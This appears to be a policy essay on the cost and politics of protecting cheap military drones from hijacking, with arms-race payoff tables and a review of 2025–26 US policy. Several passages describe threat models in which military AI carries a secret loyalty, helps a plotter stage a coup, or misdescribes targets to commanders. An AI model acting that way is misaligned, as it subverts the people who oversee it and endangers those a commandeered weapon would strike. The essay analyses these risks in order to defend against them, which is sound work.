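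Access control works less well on an AI adviser, because it limits what the system can reach, not whether its advice is good. A traitor on a general's staff works in one headquarters, but a military may install the same model, with any flaw it has, in every headquarters on the same day.

People can also refuse orders, a safeguard that no access rule describes. Seizing a government by force has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and many attempts have failed because those people would not help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, warns that military AI could remove that obstacle by replacing them. The AI might be openly loyal to a single leader, or have a secret loyalty inserted during its development. A secret loyalty could spread if the AI then helped to build its successors. *AI-Enabled Coups* also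 notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter might not need to control most of an army's machines.

A head of state cannot commandeer weapons that the law places under his command, because he already has authority over them. A developer who secretly builds a loyalty into a planning model is commandeering weapons, since he has no authority over them but gains control, in practice, of every weapon that acts on the model's plans. Requiring a code with each order would not stop either of them.

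The report argues that this could happen, not that it has, and there is no publicly known case of a military AI with a secret loyalty. But the report's central point does not depend on one. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike with a single small drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, and considers software the only way to reduce that number. Each of these people costs money and slows the strike down, but can also look at the target and refuse to take part.

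Split authority could preserve some of that check in a largely automated force. If an attack requires signatures from two of three officers, two people still have to agree to it. For this to work against an AI inside the command chain, the officers need time to think, information the AI did not supply, and some assurance that refusing will not end their careers.

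## What protection costs on cheap drones

A safeguard that adds 5% to the price of the example munition could double the price of a small drone. Armies now buy small drones by the tens of thousands, so many of the weapons an enemy might try to hijack are those whose price would rise by the largest percentage if they were protected.

An attritable weapon is one cheap enough that a commander accepts its loss. Such weapons vary widely in price. Replicator, a Pentagon initiative announced in August 2023 to field thousands of attritable systems within two years, reportedly included an uncrewed undersea vehicle as well as small aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). A commercially derived drone uses parts or software made for civilians, such as a racing drone's motors and radio or an open autopilot. Many attack drones are both attritable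 and commercially derived, so their makers have little to spend on each one and start from components not designed to resist an enemy.

### A fixed cost under a fixed budget

Suppose a security module costs $1,000 to buy and install, whatever it protects. With $200 million, an army could buy 10,000 of the example munitions without the module or about 9,520 with it. With $10 million, it could buy 10,000 unprotected drones at $1,000 each, or 5,000 protected ones. If the module costs c and the weapon costs p, the army gives up this share of its weapons:

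share lost = c / (p + c)

Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's $1.1 billion programme for cheap attack drones, falls between these two cases. The *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through the Navy contracting programme S2MARTS, fixed the price of a long-range drone at $4,500, a close-quarters drone at $3,500 and a munition for either at $3,250.

| Weapon | Price | Protected weapons for the price of 10,000 unprotected | Share lost |
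|---|---|---|---|
| Example munition | $20,000 | 9,520 | 5% |
| Long-range drone with munition | $7,750 | 8,860 | 11% |
| Close-quarters drone with munition | $6,750 | 8,710 | 13% |
| Small drone | $1,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

The smaller force may still be better. If an army would lose 10% of its unprotected weapons to forged orders, and the module prevents this, the module is worth buying for the example munition. For the $1,000 drone, the army would have to lose half its unprotected drones this way before the module broke even. But this comparison leaves out the damage a hijacked drone could do to its owner's side. If it destroys a $5 million radar, preventing two such strikes would pay for the $10 million of modules needed to protect all 10,000 drones.

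The module's share of the cost grows as drones get cheaper. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* described a plan to cut the price per drone from $5,000 to $2,300 over four rounds of orders. By June 2026 the Department of War was aiming for about $3,000. On a fixed budget, adding a $1,000 module to each drone would mean buying 17% fewer drones at $5,000 each, 25% fewer at $3,000 and 30% fewer at $2,300.

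### Weight, time and paperwork

A 50-gram tamper-detecting enclosure adds 2.5% to the weight of a 2 kg quadcopter. Hovering power rises faster than weight, so a drone that could hover for ten minutes loses about 22 seconds of flight. The designer could instead take the 50 grams from a 500-gram warhead, but Drone Dominance accepts no warhead under 500 grams for close-quarters drones. Power use matters much less, since a security chip might draw one watt while the motors draw about 300.

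Certification is hard to fit into a fast production cycle. The Secretary of Defense's memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) calls for buying drones in small lots refreshed every few months. If certification took six months and the maker changed the design every three months, soldiers would always fly either an uncertified version or an outdated one.

Delays are also expensive for manufacturers. Under the S2MARTS terms, a maker that delivers more than five months after the order loses 20% of the payment. If all 4,000 drones in a minimum long-range order arrived late, the penalty would be about $5.2 million, or $1,290 per drone. A maker that discovered a security flaw in the fifth month would have a strong reason to ship the drones and fix the flaw later.

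The handling rules for military cryptographic equipment do not suit a weapon that its owner expects to lose. Units track some of this equipment by serial number, lock it up and report any missing item as a security incident. The Department of Defense memorandum treats small drones as "consumable commodities, not durable property". A platoon that loses ten drones in a morning can't investigate each one. Commercial cryptography avoids much of this burden, though someone still has to manage the keys.

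Protection can also make repairs harder. Photographs in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* show American cavalry soldiers in Germany learning to solder during a three-week course on building their own drones. Soldiers with these skills can make one working drone out of two wrecks. But secure boot and unique keys may stop the salvaged parts from working together, and a protective coating makes them difficult to solder. A tool for registering replacement parts would help the soldiers, but an enemy who captured it could use it too.

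Cryptographic protection also complicates sharing drones with allies. An army that wants to give an ally 5,000 drones at short notice may first have to remove any cryptography it is not allowed to release. A separate export version needs its own testing and splits the production run. Using published algorithms reduces this problem.

### Valid orders refused

A safeguard sometimes blocks a valid order, for example because a clock has drifted, a key has expired in the warehouse or a connector is dirty. If this happens on 2% of valid launches, a stock of 10,000 weapons is in effect 200 weapons smaller. Those 200 weapons would be worth $200,000 if they were $1,000 drones, or $4 million if they were the example munitions.

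These refusals may come in clusters. Suppose a unit launches 30 drones at a time. If each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, the unit will usually lose none or one, and will lose four or more in only about 0.3% of launches. But if the cause is a key change that never reached the unit, all 30 may refuse at once. If that happens in one of every 50 launches, the average refusal rate is still 2%, but the unit loses all its drones for that launch.

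The safeguard may well lock crews out of their own drones during a major attack, when jamming blocks key changes and crews are in a hurry. The soldiers might then disable it on their other drones, as soldiers in Ukraine removed DJI's flight limits. Crews can catch many lockouts by testing the authorization before launch, while they still have time to reload a key or pick up another drone.

A 2% rate of wrongful refusals is small compared with how often cheap drones have failed for other reasons. In the first Drone Dominance competition, early in 2026, only 24% of drones flew 10 km (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In the second competition, all 11 models that operators evaluated at long distance reached 15 km. As drones become more reliable, wrongful refusals will make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

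### What the Pentagon checks

The Blue List is the Pentagon's catalogue of drones, components and software that military units may buy and operate. The Defense Innovation Unit says it launched the list in 2020 and had processed 81 companies by December 2025, when it handed the list to the Defense Contract Management Agency.

*Inside Unmanned Systems* describes three checks that go beyond the legal bans on Chinese and certain other parts. A counterintelligence agency examines who owns and controls the manufacturer. An outside assessor takes the drone apart and compares its components with the maker's list, which has revealed counterfeit parts and chips of unknown origin that had been wiped. A cyber assessment covers passwords, configuration management and firmware security, and finds about ten vulnerabilities per model on average.

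That average is hard to interpret, because a weak password and a flaw that gives an attacker full control may each count as one vulnerability. Still, these makers chose to submit their drones for inspection, so uninspected products are probably no better. The teardown checks where the parts came from but does not measure how long a captured drone could protect its keys.

Kaneshiro (2026) reports in *DCMA conducts interagency Small Unmanned Aerial Systems, Blue List training* that the agency has cut the time it takes to get on the list from months to as little as days. This removes much of the delay from certification, but an assessor with only a few days is less likely to find a subtle flaw.

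### What the Pentagon pays for

Harper reported in September that the Pentagon had ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Drone Dominance competition and planned to buy about 60,000 more from the nine companies that led the second. West, who now directs the Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate that the goal was over 200,000 drones by January 2028 (West 2026).

The S2MARTS request for the second round required a safe-and-arm device, a wireless command link and resilience to jamming, but it did not require the link to encrypt or authenticate commands. Its cybersecurity rules covered the makers' own computer systems. Evaluators gave heavy weight to qualities such as strike accuracy and speed of deployment. Makers could also improve their chances with a drone that continued its mission after losing its link.

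Under these rules, the price is fixed, so the maker pays for any added protection and the Pentagon gets the same number of drones. Spending $100 per drone on security would cost a company with the largest order, 8,000 drones, $800,000 and might not improve its score. Some makers may authenticate commands anyway, since customers could ask for it later, but the competition gives them little reason to.

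The programme's supply-chain schedule is stricter about where components come from. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, from February 2027 any military-grade encryption hardware in the radio must come from outside China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. From August 2027 an American entity must control the flight controller's source code and let the government audit it on request. These rules make it harder to hide a malicious change in a drone's firmware, but a drone with no encryption hardware could still comply with the February rule.

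The requirements may be getting tighter. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* lists a document on software safety for armed drones among those for the third round, which closed to applicants in October.

Replicator offers less evidence. It was supposed to field thousands of systems by August 2025, but the Congressional Research Service cites a former defense official who said that only hundreds were in the field by then. The Pentagon released little information about the systems, citing operational security. Its inspector general completed the *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), but the report is classified and has no redacted version. Neither programme appears to have published what it spends on security per drone, so outsiders have no figures comparable to GAO's older ones for anti-tamper protection.

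### Wartime production in Ukraine and Russia

Most public evidence about the security of Ukrainian and Russian drones comes from battlefield incidents. These incidents suggest that some drones lack command authentication or video encryption, but they do not show how common this is.

Many small attack drones on both sides send ordinary analogue video that anyone with a suitable receiver can watch. Hobby radios tend to pair a drone with its controller mainly to stop pilots from interfering with one another, which is much easier than keeping out an enemy.

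Both countries have paid for features that keep drones flying through jamming, such as fibre-optic cables and optical navigation. These priorities make sense because jamming is a constant problem, and neither side is publicly known to have turned a hijacked drone on its owner.

### How much protection a cheap drone needs

The Department of Defense memorandum compares small drones to munitions rather than expensive aircraft, and the case for protecting them lightly rests on that comparison. An enemy that already makes huge numbers of drones gains little by stealing one more. A one-way attack drone flies for minutes, which leaves a hijacker little time. If a design turns out to be weak, the army can replace it soon, since the Pentagon expects to replace Replicator's systems with new designs much sooner than it would replace an aircraft carrier.

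These points are convincing for a single drone, but cheap drones are usually copies of one another. The largest long-range order is for 8,000 drones worth $36 million. If they share a secret key, the capture of one may endanger the rest. A software flaw can also affect the whole order, and a flaw in an autopilot or radio that several companies use can affect the products of each.

A drone may fly for only 15 minutes, but its keys and software also have to stay secure while it is in storage. Replacing it may also be slow. Component shortages delayed deliveries from the winners of the first Drone Dominance competition (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

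The argument from short life is even weaker for reusable drones. In July the Pentagon expanded its Drone Dominance Program to include drones that drop bombs and return, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adds bombers to Drone Dominance Program* (2026). A hijacker could send one of these drones back to its crew, who would be expecting it to return.

A cheap drone probably doesn't need heavy protection against capture if nothing inside it helps an enemy control other drones. Shared keys and shared software flaws deserve far more attention than any one drone's circuit board.

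### Protections that cost little per drone

Signed firmware is mostly a one-time engineering expense. If developing it costs $2 million, a company that sells 4,000 drones has to recover $500 on each, while one that sells 60,000 has to recover about $33. The Pentagon could pay for the development once and give the software to every maker, although a flaw in it would then affect all of their drones.

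Giving each drone a unique key is cheaper. If loading a different key takes a factory worker 30 seconds, 60,000 drones require 500 hours of work, which at $40 an hour is 33 cents per drone. All 60,000 32-byte keys would take up less than two megabytes. Distributing the keys is harder, because when units exchange drones, the right keys must reach the right control stations.

A commercial security chip to hold the key typically costs a few dollars. If $1.1 billion buys 200,000 drones with their munitions and ground equipment, adding a $5 chip to each drone would mean buying about 180 fewer drones. Adding a $1,000 module to each would mean buying about 31,000 fewer.

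Expensive protection can go in the control station instead. Drone Dominance makers supply one set of ground equipment for every 20 drones, so a $1,000 module in each set adds $50 per drone. The module could guard the private key used to sign orders, so that the drones carry only the public key. With the price of a $1,000 drone raised to $1,050, an army with $10 million could still buy about 9,520 drones, the same number as in the example munition's case.

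Some improvements need no new hardware. CNA's *Securing UAS Fleets from Cyber Attacks*, a report on drones made in the United States or approved for the Blue List, found that operators can fix many vulnerabilities with simple configuration changes. Turning on MAVLink's message signing is one such change. Federal guidance from November 2025 requires data encryption, secure firmware updates and multifactor authentication for agencies' drones, according to *Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

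Unique keys do not protect against shared software flaws, but buying from nine companies limits the damage if their software is truly different.

The Pentagon now has an official who could require the cheap protections. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives this official authority over technical and safety certification standards for most of the department's unmanned systems. If the official required signed firmware and unique keys in every small attack drone, no maker would lose a competition because it had paid for them.

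## Whether competing militaries would accept the costs

Some safeguards cost a few dollars per drone, but others cost months of delay or the chance to hit a target. The race argument predicts that competing armed forces will neglect them:

1. Each side gains by fielding autonomous weapons before its rival does.
2. Safeguards take time and money.
3. The harm from a commandeered fleet is uncertain, and part of it falls on other people.
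4. Therefore each side invests less in safeguards than would be best for both.

The conclusion follows only if the advantage of being early is larger than the harm that a side expects to suffer itself.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries A and B each decide whether to protect their weapons or rush them into service unprotected. If only one rushes, it gains 3 points of military advantage and the other loses 3. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Each unprotected fleet also causes 4 points of expected harm because it could be commandeered. In the first version of this example, the fleet's owner suffers 1 of those points and people in third countries suffer the other 3.

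| | B protects | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +2 |
| A rushes | A: +2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by rushing, because it gets 2 instead of 0 if B protects and −1 instead of −3 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get −1, although they would each have got 0 if both had protected. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The third countries suffer 6 points of harm, which neither A nor B takes into account.

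In the second version, a hijacked weapon would strike its owner, so the owner suffers all 4 points.

| | B protects | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: −1 |
| A rushes | A: −1, B: −3 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Now each side does better by protecting its weapons, even if the other rushes. The safeguards pay for themselves, and nobody needs a treaty.

A's choice depends on how likely its officers think hijacking is. If they think it is half as likely as it really is, they count 2 points of harm instead of 4 and rush. The race argument applies mainly to safeguards that are slow or expensive. Adding a $5 security chip gives up almost no advantage, so it is worth doing in either version.

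Harm to third countries can also hurt the weapons' owner. Senator Gallego warned that an ally might close its bases after a bad strike, and the country that was hit might retaliate.

### Which safeguards serve their owner

Protection against foreign capture mostly belongs in the second table. An enemy who extracts a fleet's key will use it against the owner, so the owner has a selfish reason to invest in anti-tamper protection, command authentication and separate keys. The Pentagon has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999 without any rival promising to do the same. But self-interest isn't always enough. The Air Force left Predator video unencrypted for years, and the second Drone Dominance competition did not require makers to authenticate commands.

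Protection against a military's own AI is closer to the cases in the first table. Requiring a person to approve each attack, or giving that person a source of information the AI does not control, slows every strike. The danger is also easier to doubt, because there is no publicly known case of a military AI deliberately misdirecting a weapon. The victims might also be foreign civilians, as they were when outdated data led to the Minab school strike.

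If this classification is right, we should expect a military in an arms race to keep or tighten its rules against foreign tampering but loosen the checks that restrain its own AI.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense's July 2025 memorandum on drones contains the first half of the race argument almost word for word. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that adversaries together make millions of cheap drones a year and that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". He rescinded policies that had slowed production, and he gave combat units authority to buy and operate drones. Breaking Defense reported that every Army squad was to have small attack drones by the end of September 2026 and that troops could modify drones in the field.

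Treating small drones as consumables took them out of older tracking systems, according to Fox News. This saves paperwork, but an army that does not know which drones it has lost cannot tell which keys to revoke. Giving each drone its own key is therefore less useful unless units track losses in some other way.

In a January 2026 memorandum, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth extended the argument to AI in general. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI's behaviour matches what people want from it. In the terms of the tables, he judged that the advantage of rushing exceeds the expected harm.

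According to Air University, he also said the Pentagon would treat barriers in testing, and in the security approval required to run software, as "operational risks". The Pentagon's AI office was to measure how fast it deployed AI and report at least monthly. This year's budget request would cut the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

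Meanwhile, the rules against foreign interference became stricter. The Pentagon is phasing in bans on certain foreign drone parts, and new equipment must use quantum-resistant cryptography from January 2027. The sorting predicts this pattern, but there are exceptions. The Pentagon's September instruction requires a person to review AI-written code in critical functions. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, Congress has also passed a law requiring the Pentagon to write an AI security framework that covers insider threats, corrupted training data and tampering. The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh those risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

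The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could make the US military more or less willing to accept the costs of protecting its autonomous weapons. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, and that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. A November 30 memorandum sets deadlines of January 7 for nominating its commander and October 2027 for initial operations, Vincent reported. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy assets that cost more than the US weapons used against them.

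Large numbers of drones help in a mission like that, but a single headquarters could also require the same safeguards in every service's drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that congressional officials who favour such a command said it would bring guardrails as well as authority, including over testing. However, centralizing control could also let a corrupted planner reach more weapons.

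### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

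On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

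The dispute was over what a weapon's rightful owner may do with AI, so Anthropic's terms would not have stopped a hijacker. The dispute is more relevant here for its effect on suppliers' incentives. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Another supplier that doubts its model's reliability now has a financial reason to keep quiet, and a military that hears fewer warnings will underestimate the risk. There is also a security argument for the Pentagon's position, since an attacker could misuse a supplier's power to shut a model down.

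### The Senate's proposed rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons as part of its draft of the 2027 defense act. According to Arms Control Today, the rules would require that operators can supervise the weapons, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets. Testers would check that the weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", and AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

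These rules would protect against commandeering mainly through testing. A method of ending an attack is only an off-switch, and the published descriptions do not mention hardware-level human authorization. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could weaken the race argument because officers who can see how often weapons go wrong would find it harder to assume that the risk is small.

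*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the amendment would in effect override parts of the White House's plan to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who had added the amendment, voted against the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

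The war then delayed the whole bill. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July, and a week later the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). As of mid-October, the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 4, the final text was days away, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It was not yet public whether that text would keep the weapons rules.

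Paul Scharre and retired general Jack Shanahan told a conference in June that Congress should pass a law instead of leaving the matter to Pentagon policy. Scharre wanted a general framework that would still let the Pentagon adapt quickly. A law would bind a future defense secretary who wanted to go faster, but it would not slow a rival military.

### Russia and China

Russia set up its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2025, a year after Ukraine. Its conduct in the war in Ukraine suggests that it prefers drones that keep attacking to drones that stop in doubtful cases. Its drones over Kyiv picked their own targets when jammed, and Russian volunteers removed the flight limits from DJI drones. But these examples only concern limits on what drones can do. They don't show that Russia would reject keys or anti-tamper protection, which it has every reason to want.

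The evidence on China is harder to apply. Chinese courts and police have punished people for removing limits from civilian drones, but this does not show what the Chinese military requires of its own weapons. The military might rush weapons into use even while the state enforces limits on civilian drones.

In the first table, A should rush whether or not B does, so ignorance about a rival does not change the choice. It does change the politics, because a delay is easier to defend to voters if the rival is known to be delaying too. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, names China and Russia among the adversaries to deter and complains about the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology.

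### Does speed keep the peace?

The officials argue that rapid adoption of AI and drones deters attacks, and that a war would kill far more people than a hijacking. Suppose that fielding a fleet a year earlier, without protection against hijacking, lowers the chance of a war from 3% to 2%, and that the war would kill 100,000 people. Fielding it early then saves 1,000 lives on average. If the fleet has a 5% chance of a hijacking that kills 2,000 people, the average loss is 100 lives, so under these assumptions fielding it early saves more lives than waiting.

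The same numbers also support quick safeguards. A week's delay loses about 19 of the 1,000 lives, so a safeguard that takes a week and saves 50 by halving the risk of hijacking is worthwhile. If it took three months, the delay would lose about 250 lives, more than the safeguard saves. A general preference for speed is therefore not enough to decide whether to add a safeguard, because the answer depends on how long that safeguard takes.

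Deterrence also depends on weapons working for their owner. A rival that thinks it can ground or redirect a fleet has little reason to fear it, so the case for putting speed ahead of security is weakest for command authentication and key management.

Officials also say that the chain of command will preserve control. The White House memorandum of June 2026 kept earlier language on human accountability but dropped several layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). *Speed Over Caution* concludes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as goals the Pentagon can pursue at the same time. That can work for many safeguards, since one team can design a cryptographic key system while another tests the motor.

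It works less well against an AI inside the command chain, because even a careful commander can approve a target that a corrupted AI adviser has misdescribed. An article in Inkstick argues that the Pentagon's January memorandum frames safeguards as liabilities and measures success by how fast the military adopts technology rather than by how reliable the technology is. An official judged on monthly deployment figures has little incentive to look for reasons to postpone a deployment.

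### What rivals could agree on

Each military wants to be able to hijack its rival's weapons, so neither will help the other protect its weapons against tampering. But neither wants a third party or an uncontrolled AI to attack it with its rival's weapons. Rivals therefore share an interest in requiring human authorization and limiting AI in the command chain, even though these are the safeguards each is most tempted to skip.

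Competing military powers have agreed to controls on their weapons before. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to a protocol that requires some land mines to stop working after a set time. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment included inspections. Donald Trump and Xi met in September 2026, but the debate in Washington was about AI export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

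Promises about conventional weapons would need some checking, because in the first table a country that secretly rushes while its rival protects gets 2 points a year instead of 0. If the rival notices after a year and starts rushing too, the cheating country gets −1 every year from then on, which cancels its gain in two years and leaves it worse off after that. If the rival takes five years to notice, the cheating country has gained 10 points, which take ten more years to cancel. An agreement is therefore more stable when it covers safeguards that inspectors can check quickly.

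| Safeguard | What inspectors could check | What would remain uncertain or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper protection | Almost nothing | The details, which would help an enemy defeat it |
| Command authentication | Whether the owner uses published algorithms | The keys, and the program that does the checking |
| Fuzes that sense launch | Whether sample fuzes stay safe without a launch | Later changes to the fuze's software |
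| Hardware-level human authorization | Whether sample weapons refuse to fire without a person's approval | Whether the approver had good information |
| Limits on an inside AI's role | Written rules and staffing | What the planning software really does |

Inspectors can check hardware fairly well by sampling. If a tenth of a declared stock lacks the authorization circuit, inspectors who pick 30 weapons at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one without it. Testing the weapons with the warhead removed and the target-recognition software erased would protect most of the owner's secrets. The owner could still hide an undeclared stock. Software is much harder to check, because the owner can replace it after the inspectors leave.

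Records could help after an attack if weapons stored the digital fingerprints that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a record. It reveals nothing useful about the record's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them. A country could deposit the fingerprints with a neutral body and keep the records secret. After a disputed strike, it would release one record, and the neutral body would check whether it matched its fingerprint.

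This would matter most when a country says that someone hijacked its weapon. The country that was attacked has to decide whether to retaliate, and an aggressor could falsely claim the same thing. A matching record would show what orders the weapon had received, but if an AI with inside access had sent them, they would look like the country's own orders.
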